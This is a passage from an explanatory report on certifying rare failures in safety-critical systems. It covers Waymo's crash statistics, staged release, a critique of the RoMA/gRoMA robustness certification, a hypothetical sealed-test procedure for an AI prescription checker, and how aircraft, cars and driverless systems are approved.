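By Teoh and colleagues' count, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, and at that rate Waymo would have had about six. Whether its record demonstrates an improvement depends on the missing number:

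| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Below the human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | no |
| 3 | 2.9 | no |

RAND used a different benchmark, the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, the record in June would have been just short of showing that the cars met that benchmark. The national rate is lower than the local benchmark partly because it includes freeways and because the local benchmark counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

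Serious injuries may be a poor guide to the death rate, because a driverless car could make mistakes that people don't, and those could be deadlier. For human drivers, roughly one in ten of the crashes in the first row of Waymo's table would be fatal. If the same were true of Waymo's crashes, its deaths would be down by 95% too. Waymo has also replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These were all crashes between human drivers, so the replays can't show whether driverless cars would cause fatal crashes of a kind that people don't.

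Measuring the death rate will take much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring it requires 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take 42 years at 4 million miles a week.

### New software and new cities

Waymo changed its software and its territory while it accumulated these miles. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the record comes from the first half of 2026. The company pools all its software versions because each one alone has too few crashes to analyse. The result is an average over versions that are mostly no longer in use, but a regulator has to decide about the current one.

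The average reduction in injury crashes has stayed steady as mileage has grown. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers over 7.1 million miles, and the figure is 82% after 38 times as many miles. Waymo (2026) notes that its results held up as it began serving airports and expanded to Atlanta. The Atlanta data support this for injury crashes, since Waymo had about 7 where human drivers would have had 56. The data show little about serious injuries, because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes in the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had about a 15% chance of having none.

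Insurers face the same problem when they set a price for a new city. Jang estimated how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own crash record rather than to the average of all cities. Even with 116 million miles of driving across four cities, the estimate was only 12% to 46%.

Minor crashes can give early warning of a bad update. Suppose a new version is three times as dangerous as the old one. Over the next two weeks, or 8 million miles, the fleet would have about 16 injury crashes instead of 5, which Waymo would surely notice. But there would still be a 77% chance of no serious crash. If the update made only serious crashes more common, Waymo might not find out for months.

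### What the crash rates missed

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

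Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so nobody could have predicted this from it. A freeway comparison wouldn't have shown the problem either, because the cars didn't hit anything. If closures are rare and the workers get out of the way, a car that mishandles every closure can keep an excellent crash rate for a long time. Several cars made the same mistake, which suggests a shared fault. The 95% ranges above assume that crashes are independent, so they don't account for a fault that causes many crashes on the same night.

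By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). CBT News had already mentioned "a string of recent recalls" in its coverage of the IIHS study.

California's decision is compatible with the statistics, because the cars can be much safer than human drivers on an average city mile and still be unfit for a freeway with roadworks. A regulator that relies on a service record therefore needs to know which situations the miles covered. It should also count dangerous acts that caused no harm, such as driving into a closure, because they are likely to be far more common than the deaths they might cause.

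### Gaps in crash reporting

Most of these figures depend on a 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. It requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and IIHS (2026) calls it the only national requirement of its kind. But it doesn't require them to report how far the vehicles drive. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the others.

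Waymo's record is weak evidence about driverless cars in general, because a company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ended its driverless service in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, but without the mileage they couldn't tell whether that was many or few.

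The crash reports also need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records, which described only 977 incidents. They then dropped a quarter of the incidents because they happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or involved a car that a person was driving. Operators also describe driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver and Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searches for "none" will find 455 Waymo crashes and one other crash.

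The companies write the descriptions, and Jang found that they often leave out important facts. In 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description didn't mention it. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the crashes from these descriptions. In 26 cases the record of where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had struck the other one, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. A regulator that uses AI models to read incident reports could adopt the companies' version of events.

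NHTSA changed the reporting rules in June 2025. Companies now have to report a crash that injures no one and does less than $1,000 of damage only if the driverless car struck something or was the only vehicle involved (Waymo, 2025). No statistics on human drivers follow that rule, so Waymo had to drop its comparison of all crashes. It kept its comparisons of injury and airbag crashes because companies must still report all of those.

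Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require mileage to be reported by month and place, and that it mark one main record for each crash. For AI agents, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of tasks performed.

### Staged release

A new system has no service record, so companies usually use *staged release*, in which they expand use in steps and the record of each step has to justify the next.

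An example from Strigini (2025) helps explain why it makes sense to start small. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The chance of failure on the first mission is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it due to the possibility of the higher failure rate. After 1,000 missions without a failure, that higher rate is nearly ruled out, and the chance of failure on the next mission falls to about one in seven million. But if the higher rate were only one in 10,000, 1,000 missions without a failure would barely change the estimate.

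In practice, nobody knows how rare the failures of a faulty system would be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, therefore assume the worst, using conservative Bayesian inference. Let *a* be the assessor's confidence, before release, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through all the trips so far without one. The chance that the system will now complete *k* times as many further trips safely is

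[*a* + (1 − *a*)*x*¹⁺ᵏ] / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*x*].

The assessor uses the value of *x* that makes this chance smallest. A fault that often causes accidents would already have caused one, and a fault that very rarely does is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst case lies in between. For *k* = 1, the worst case is a fault that had about an even chance of causing an accident by now.

The result depends on the ratio of future to past trips, not on the number of trips:

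| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who starts out 82% confident can let a fleet that has driven a million miles safely drive another million, with at least a 95% chance of no accident. In the last row, the prior is almost as high as the target, so the safe record adds hardly anything. A company that keeps doubling its mileage takes a new risk of an accident of up to 5% each time. Under the model's assumptions, these risks can't add up to more than 18%, the assessor's original doubt.

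How long the permitted mileage lasts depends on how fast the fleet grows. Suppose a fleet has driven safely for one year and is permitted five times that mileage again. If the fleet stays the same size, the permitted mileage lasts five more years. If the company instead adds the same number of cars every month from the start, total mileage grows with the square of time. It reaches six times the first year's mileage after √6, or about 2.45, years, so the permitted mileage lasts less than a year and a half.

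Bishop and colleagues describe a company that runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. Under the same ratio of five, its permitted mileage would last ten years with five vehicles but only ten months with the expansion. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15 months. A regulator could use this calculation to set a maximum rate of growth.

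The method suits simple vehicles in closed sites, such as a self-driving truck in a mine, where an assessor might reasonably believe that a safety system has no faults, but nobody believes this of a car in city traffic. Bishop and colleagues show that the formula still works approximately for a short time if the assessor is fairly confident that accidents are very rare. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and the approximation holds for the first million kilometres.

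Under this method, a single accident removes all confidence in the car's safety. That is sensible early on, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be strong evidence that a car doesn't meet a target of one in 100 million. But a large fleet will have accidents even if its cars are acceptably safe, and Waymo, with 183 injury crashes, is long past the stage for which the formula was designed. Ordinary statistics work once there are many accidents. Bishop and colleagues admit that their method doesn't cover the period when a fleet has had only a few, and Waymo may be in that period now for deaths.

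Miles driven before an update count in full only if the assessor is sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, as in Zhao and colleagues' calculation.

### The public as test subjects

Staged release exposes the public to a system when its makers know least about it. Unlike passengers, pedestrians and other drivers have no say in whether they are exposed. Strigini (2023) observes that people may accept a low probability of accidents and still be uneasy when that probability is uncertain, as it always is at the start of a release.

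Supporters reply that the roads are already dangerous. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public has expected driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills large numbers of people. Waymo argues similarly, citing RAND's finding that releasing driverless cars early saves more lives than waiting.

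This reply is a good one for Waymo on the city streets where it has driven for years, because its cars probably make pedestrians there safer. It is much weaker for a company's first million miles, or for Waymo's first miles on freeways, because nobody yet knows whether the cars are safer than the drivers they replace.

At that stage, the small size of the experiment is the better defence. If a new car were ten times as deadly as the average human driver and nobody knew it, it would kill 0.1 people on average in its first million miles, but 11 in its first 100 million. A company that wants to test on public roads should therefore have to publish its mileage and incidents from the first day, so that other road users, and the regulator who can stop its cars, learn of a problem while the fleet is still small.

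## What would a full certification procedure look like?

Waymo's record took years of driving, but a regulator has to decide about a new system before it has one. The regulator needs a procedure that starts with a required failure rate and ends with a yes or no. Levy and Perl propose one for AI, modelled on aircraft certification. The first half of their procedure is sound, but the calculation in the second half can't support the very low failure rates it is meant for. A procedure based on counting failures in random tests would work better, as long as the regulator sets the rules in advance.

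### Levy and Perl's two stages

First, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable failure rate, and ε, the range of variations the system must handle, such as glare on a camera lens or a question phrased differently. A tester then calculates an upper bound on how often variations within ε make the system fail. The system gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than δ. The tester doesn't need the model's weights, and anyone can repeat the test with the same δ and ε to challenge the certificate. A material update, or a change in where the system operates, requires a new test.

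The test uses two existing tools. The first, *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), takes one image that a network classifies correctly and makes, say, 1,000 randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most plausible wrong label and counts a failure if that confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 60%. Failures may be too rare to appear among 1,000 copies, so RoMA fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the recorded confidences and calculates how much of the curve lies above the threshold.

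In one example, the average confidence in the wrong label was 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The threshold was therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which implies that about 4% of altered copies would fail. When the confidences don't follow a bell curve, RoMA transforms them to fit one, and reports no result if that doesn't work. Fewer than 13% of 10,000 small test photos gave a bell curve without the transformation. With it, RoMA produced a result for about 90% of the photos in one experiment.

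The second tool, gRoMA (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), averages RoMA's results over many images of one category, such as pedestrians. It then calculates a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

### The emergency-braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. They set δ at one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three causes: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The failure rate for each cause is weighted by how often that cause occurs. If glare were present 1% of the time and received half of δ, the system could fail in glare at a rate of 5×10⁻⁸ per hour, 50 times the overall limit. The tester would then run gRoMA on pictures of pedestrians with simulated glare, scratches and noise. If the system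 failed because of glare from one angle, the developer could retrain it on such pictures and try again.

The example contains no measurements. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave testing on a real system to future work.

It also compares two different units, since RoMA's result is a failure rate per altered image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow one misread image about every 9,300 hours. If every misread image counted as a failure, the hourly limit would require a rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ per image. One misread image might not matter, because the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later, but lasting glare could cause a hundred misreadings in a row. To convert one rate into the other, somebody has to decide how many misread images make a failure and find out how often a pedestrian is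 in front of the car.

A more basic problem is that gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. The network in the 2023 experiment misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, and none of those errors lowered its robustness scores of 99.5% to 99.9%. A braking system could fail to detect a certain kind of pedestrian in perfect light and still get a good score. RoMA also ignores wrong answers given with low confidence. The rationale is that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low, but an emergency brake has no time to do that.

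### Can the calculation support one in a billion?

On a bell curve, a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 recorded confidences is typically only a little over three standard deviations above the average, so the tester has no data near the threshold. Even if the confidences do follow a bell curve, chance variation in the 1,000 copies could make the estimated failure rate too low by a factor of about five.

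If the curve isn't normal, the error can be far larger. Suppose one altered copy in 100,000 has glare at an angle that always makes the network fail, and all the others follow a perfect bell curve. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99% chance of missing the glare. RoMA could then report one failure in a billion when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Its check for normality wouldn't help, because it only examines the copies in the sample.

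Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover this error, since it allows only for chance in the choice of images. It also needs a very large sample when the margin is small. For a margin *t* and a probability *α* of being wrong, it requires ln(1/*α*)/(2*t*²) images. Levy and Perl mention that a developer can use it to calculate the sample needed for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result, which is about 2.3×10¹⁸ images. At a billion images a second, the test would take 73 years. Under the zero-failure rule, 4.6 billion random images without a failure would support the same claim, and the test would take 53 days at 1,000 images a second.

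The difference is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for results that vary widely between 0 and 1, whereas the results for a system that almost never fails hardly vary. With a more realistic 10,000 images, the inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points, while counting failures directly and finding none would give an upper bound of 0.046%.

The published experiments also come nowhere near a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Katz measured failure rates from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. Levy and colleagues used 100 images per category and accepted an error of five percentage points, so their lowest score, 99.52%, is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 5.5%.

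*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), by Levy, Ashrov and Katz, compared RoMA with exact calculations on networks small enough to allow them, and found that the two agreed to within 1%. For a language model tested with typing errors, RoMA's estimate was 94.44% and the exact figure was 94.61%. This accuracy is good for failure rates of several per cent, but an error of 1% is ten million times the limit in the braking example.

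Levy and Perl acknowledge that industry hasn't adopted the tools, that a badly chosen ε certifies the wrong thing, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so that an unsafe system is certified. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the chosen range. They also worry that Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that some safe systems will fail to qualify. For a failure rate of one in a billion, no system could qualify, because nobody could run enough samples to finish the test.

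They also report that language models' confidences often don't follow a bell curve when the input contains typing errors. One of their remedies is to choose a different ε that does produce a bell curve, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of misspelling them. But users will still make typing errors, and a test that only replaces words doesn't measure the failures those errors cause.

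A regulator could keep the first stage, which forces an authority to state publicly what risk it accepts, and replace the second with a direct count of failures. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) outlines such a test. It requires defining the area of use precisely enough to draw random samples from it, deriving the performance requirements from a risk analysis, and testing the system on independent samples.

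### A hypothetical example: checking prescriptions

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to use an AI system that reads each prescription alongside the patient's record. The system approves most prescriptions, corrects obvious slips such as a misplaced decimal point, and sends doubtful cases to a pharmacist. The chain handles 100,000 prescriptions a day, and the regulator sets δ at one failure in 100,000 prescriptions (10⁻⁵). The figures in this example are invented, except for the statistics and the price of running the model.

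The regulator publishes the failure rule before anyone tests the system. The system fails if it approves a prescription that, in the judgement of at least two pharmacists on a panel of three, would probably kill or seriously injure a patient who followed it. This counts as a failure whether the doctor or the system made the mistake. A system that approved nothing would never fail, so the rule must also limit the share of harmless prescriptions that the system may send to a pharmacist, for example to 2%.

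The regulator also sets the operational profile, which here is a year of the chain's prescriptions for adults. A single week would provide enough cases but might miss the flu season. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) stresses that test cases must appear in proportion to their frequency in use. Engineers often save time by choosing a small set of tests that covers many combinations of conditions, but such a set doesn't show how often each combination occurs.

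A limit of 10⁻⁵ still allows an average of one dangerous approval a day, so the pharmacist who hands over the medicine has to remain as a second check. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives one in 10,000 demands as the best failure rate anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, which is ten times higher than this limit. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but also expects evidence of excellent development work and a thorough independent examination of the finished product. A medicines regulator could reasonably ask for both here.

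### Sealed cases and a checked grader

The tester draws 630,000 prescriptions, about one in 58, at random from the year's records and keeps them secret from the developer. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) requires test data to be collected independently of the development data. Otherwise a good result may show only that the developer optimised the system for the test.

Test cases are harder to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can record every question. The tester should run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor, or use each case only once. If the developer receives the failed cases to repair the system, those cases can't appear in another test.

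Checking 630,000 answers by hand would cost too much, so the tester needs an automatic grader. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify a language model with an imperfect one. People first label a small sample to estimate the share of real failures the grader catches (*TPR*) and the share of good answers it wrongly flags (*FPR*). If the model failed at exactly the limit δ, the grader would be expected to flag a share *FPR* + (*TPR* − *FPR*)δ of its answers. The tester subtracts a margin from this figure for the uncertainty in all three measured shares, then compares the result with the share actually flagged. The method works for the fairly high failure rates studied in the paper, whose main simulation used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 automatic ones.

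This method doesn't work for the prescriptions, because false alarms would far outnumber real failures. If the grader catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the tester would need people to label about 30 million good answers to distinguish a perfect system from one exactly at the limit. That is nearly 50 times as many good answers as the test contains. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

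Pharmacists should instead review every answer that the grader flags, which means checking about 630 false alarms, or 53 hours of work. If the grader misses 1% of planted failures, the test needs about 6,000 more cases. The tester has to choose the grader on separate data, because trying several graders on the test itself and keeping the most lenient one makes the test easier to pass.

### Searching for failures before the count

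Before the sealed test, testers should look for failures where they are most likely, for example in cases involving patients with kidney disease or drugs with similar names. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a way to automate this search. The paper comes from DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses ships and industrial equipment, among other things. A simple statistical model predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and the tester concentrates the runs there. The tester then reweights the results, as in other kinds of importance sampling, and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. In simulations of a car's cruise control and a drone, this gave tighter bounds than ordinary random tests.

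The boundary is easier to predict for a car than for a prescription, because DNV can describe the car's situation with a distance and a speed. For a prescription, the pharmacists would probably have to suggest many of the places to look.

Suppose they discover that the system approves a thousandfold overdose of one drug whenever the doctor writes the dose in micrograms, and that one prescription in 400,000 is of this kind. This fault uses up only a quarter of the permitted failure rate. The sealed test would contain one or two such cases on average, with a 21% chance of none, so the system could easily pass. But the regulator now knows which patients the fault will harm, and should insist on a repair even though the system might meet the overall limit without it. The repair creates a new version that needs its own sealed test, so it is better to search for faults before running the test.

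The count must not include cases from the search. The *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* recommends including unusual cases in the test data. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but adding extra unusual cases to a random sample without reweighting would distort the estimated failure rate.

### The count

Once the developer has frozen the system, the tester runs all 630,000 cases. The system passes if it has at most two failures. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, and one that fails twice as often has about a one in 3,000 chance. A system that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows passes 97% of the time.

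If the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 for each case, the test costs about $38,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices. The pharmacists' time, the legal work on patient records and the search for failures would probably cost more.

### Why attempts and stopping rules have to be fixed beforehand

As with the zero-failure test, the 5% figure holds only if the tester chooses the test's length in advance. If the tester extended the test to 775,000 cases after a third failure and allowed three failures, a system at the limit would have a 6.8% chance of passing.

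Starting again does more damage. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The site let some companies test many versions and publish only the best score. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor that also submits models.) The prescription test would suffer in the same way if a developer could submit many versions and mention only the one that passed:

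| True failure rate | Chance of passing in 1 attempt | In 5 attempts | In 27 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 1.2 times the limit | 1.9% | 9% | 41% |
| 1.5 times the limit | 0.4% | 2% | 11% |
| Twice the limit | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The effect of repeated attempts on buyers depends on how many applicants have bad systems. Suppose 20 applicants have systems with failure rates a tenth of the limit, and 80 have systems with failure rates 50% above it. Fewer than 2% of the certificates go to bad systems if each applicant gets one attempt, but about 31% do if each gets 27.

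Drug makers once did something similar, retesting a batch until one sample passed and then selling it, a practice known as "testing into compliance". BioPharm International describes this as the most significant abuse of statistics in the field, and traces the industry's trouble over failed results to a 1993 court case between the US government and the drug maker Barr Laboratories. Under FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a company should set the maximum number of retests in advance, keep to it whatever the results, and report every result. It may discard a failed result only if it can show that something went wrong in the laboratory.

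An AI regulator could copy most of this. The developer would register each attempt before starting it, and an attempt abandoned after the third failure would count as failed. A failed case would stay in the count even if the system passes when the tester repeats it, because a model that chooses its words partly by chance could harm one patient and not the next. The tester could remove the case only after finding a fault in the test itself, such as a corrupted patient record.

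FDA tells companies to reject a batch that fails, but the AI rule has to differ because a developer can repair a system and should be able to return with a better one. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time and publishing every score. A regulator could also make each new attempt harder. Suppose a system with a failure rate exactly at the permitted limit has a 2.5% chance of passing on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, 0.625% on the third, and half as much each time after that. Its total chance of passing never exceeds 5%, however often the developer tries. With two failures allowed per attempt, the first three attempts need about 720,000, 810,000 and 900,000 cases. A developer who gives up the right to try again can take the 630,000-case test.

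The procedure doesn't restrict what developers do in private. A developer can compare 27 versions on its own data and submit the best one, because the sealed cases are new to every version. If that version's failure rate is exactly at the limit, it still has only a 5% chance of passing.

### From the test to ordinary use

Even a careful test may have used the wrong profile or a poor grader, so the first certificate should cover a limited number of prescriptions. If the regulator accepts at most five expected failures before its first review, the cap is 5/10⁻⁵, or 500,000 prescriptions, which the chain would handle in five days. This is staged release, with the size of each stage set by how many expected failures the regulator will accept.

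During this period, the grader still checks every approval, and pharmacists review the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. The regulator suspends the certificate at the tenth confirmed failure. A system that fails at exactly the permitted rate has about a 3% chance of reaching ten failures within 500,000 prescriptions, and one that fails at three times that rate has a 93% chance. If the test was badly wrong and the system fails once in 10,000 prescriptions, the tenth failure will come after about a day.

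If the first stage passes without a failure, that result alone puts an upper bound of six per million on the failure rate. The same budget of five would then allow about 830,000 prescriptions in the next stage, and later stages can grow in the same way.

The monitoring shouldn't stop when the caps become large. DNV (2026) argues that a one-time assessment isn't enough because AI systems don't behave like fixed components. DNV sells assessments and would benefit from more demand for them, but the bugs in Anthropic's services in 2025 support its view.

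The certificate should therefore state what would end it. In this example, it would lapse after a year, or earlier if the developer changed the model, its instructions or the drug database it uses. It would also lapse if the chain began serving children, or if the share of prescriptions for patients with kidney disease rose above the certificate's limit. If the sealed cases leaked, a test the system had already passed would still be valid, but the tester would have to draw new cases before the next test.

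The certificate should also give the result in full: two failures in 630,000 prescriptions for adults, on the developer's first registered attempt, with an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence. A hospital that wants the same system for its children's ward could then see that the test did not cover children.

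## Who certifies rare failures today?

No authority currently certifies AI systems, cars or aircraft software by testing them on secret, randomly drawn cases and comparing the number of failures with a published limit, as in the pharmacy example. In most existing arrangements, the maker runs and pays for the tests, and someone else checks its documents. The arrangements differ more in who can stop the product than in who tests it.

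| Product | Who tests | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners (US) | The maker, partly through staff who act for the regulator | The maker; the public funds the regulator | The maker, and the regulator if the maker passes it on | The regulator |
| Cars (US) | The maker | The maker | The maker; the regulator gets crash reports | There is no approval, but the regulator can order a recall |
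| Cars (Europe) | The maker, with checks by an authority or its technical service | The maker | The maker and the approving authority | The approving authority |
| Medical devices (US) | The maker | The maker, including a fee to the regulator | The maker and the regulator | The regulator |
| Medical devices (Europe) | The maker | The maker, including the certifier's fee | The maker and the certifier | The certifier; authorities can also ban sales |
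| High-risk AI (EU, from December 2027) | Usually the provider | The provider | The provider, and authorities on request | Usually there is no outside certificate, but authorities can order the system off the market |
| Leading AI models | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Mostly the developer | The developer, and evaluators in part | No regular certifier |

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

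An American airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design, but the FAA leaves much of the checking to the maker. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, some employees on Boeing's payroll act as the FAA's representatives and decide whether a system meets the FAA's rules.

The FAA has a practical reason to delegate certification work to aircraft makers. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. The makers' engineers also know their aircraft best, and flying became very safe while the FAA delegated work to them.

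Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). In both crashes, a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The mistake that mattered most for certification was underrating the severity of an MCAS failure. According to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The FAA allows major failures to happen 10,000 times as often as "catastrophic" ones. It also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, but this rule doesn't cover major failures, so a design that relied on one sensor was acceptable.

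The classification assumed that pilots would react quickly. Federal guidelines allow them four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA, but that the committee thought its failure to do so was inexcusable. A perfect count of sensor failures would not have helped, because the limit on how often they could happen was wrong. For an AI system too, whoever rates the severity of a failure in effect sets how often it may happen.

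The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* blames the delegation itself. A passage quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight describes "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA. Sometimes a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the FAA never heard of them and the design didn't change enough. The report, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, blames the FAA as well as Boeing. According to Good Morning America, committee chair Peter DeFazio said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe".

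The FAA was also slow to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when China and Europe had already done so.

In 2020, Congress tightened the rules and ordered an expert review of how the FAA delegates certification work to companies. The FAA still delegates this work, but in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), it accepted all 53 of the experts' recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

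Aviation relies not on a measured failure rate but on a calculation for the hardware, a strict development process for the software (DO-178C), and an authority that can ground every aircraft of a given model. The 737 MAX shows how much the calculation and the development process depend on engineers telling the authority about their concerns.

### Cars: recall or approval

A carmaker in the United States declares that its cars meet the federal safety standards and doesn't need anyone's permission to sell them. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. But no federal standard covers how well a computer drives, so makers of driverless cars have little to certify the driving against. States fill part of the gap, which is why California, rather than NHTSA, barred Waymo from freeways.

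Self-certification is quick and makes it clear that the maker is responsible, but it means the regulator usually learns about rare failures from crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans chapters on safety cases and roadworks, but it is taking comments until July 2027.

European countries use *type approval*, in which an authority approves a design before anyone may sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully driverless vehicles, suggests in a footnote that a maker could aim for no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is only "indicative", and the maker may use another measure if it can show that its vehicle isn't unreasonably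 risky compared with similar transport.

Nobody could demonstrate the footnote's figure by driving the vehicle before it goes on sale. Under the zero-failure rule, the vehicle would have to drive 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless vehicles had driven a little over a third of that distance by June 2026.

The regulation also contains tests with clear pass-or-fail criteria. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h has to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. The authority, or a testing company that works for it, may check any requirement on a track. These tests detect a vehicle that can't perform a basic task, but they provide little evidence about rare failures, because even 20 successful runs of one scenario are compatible with a 14% failure rate in that scenario.

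### UN Regulation No. 185

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless systems (Gardner, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Its companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

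Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. The global rule binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that decides it can't adopt the rule only has to give its reasons. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the American law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt it.

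Both rules require the same things of the maker:

- a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and reducing risks, which auditors check
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are in use
- a recorder in each vehicle that stores safety data

In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, the Japanese co-chair explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

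The rules don't appear to set a failure rate. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the global rule. The draft does contain sentences such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS means automated driving system), which, read literally, sets a limit of zero.

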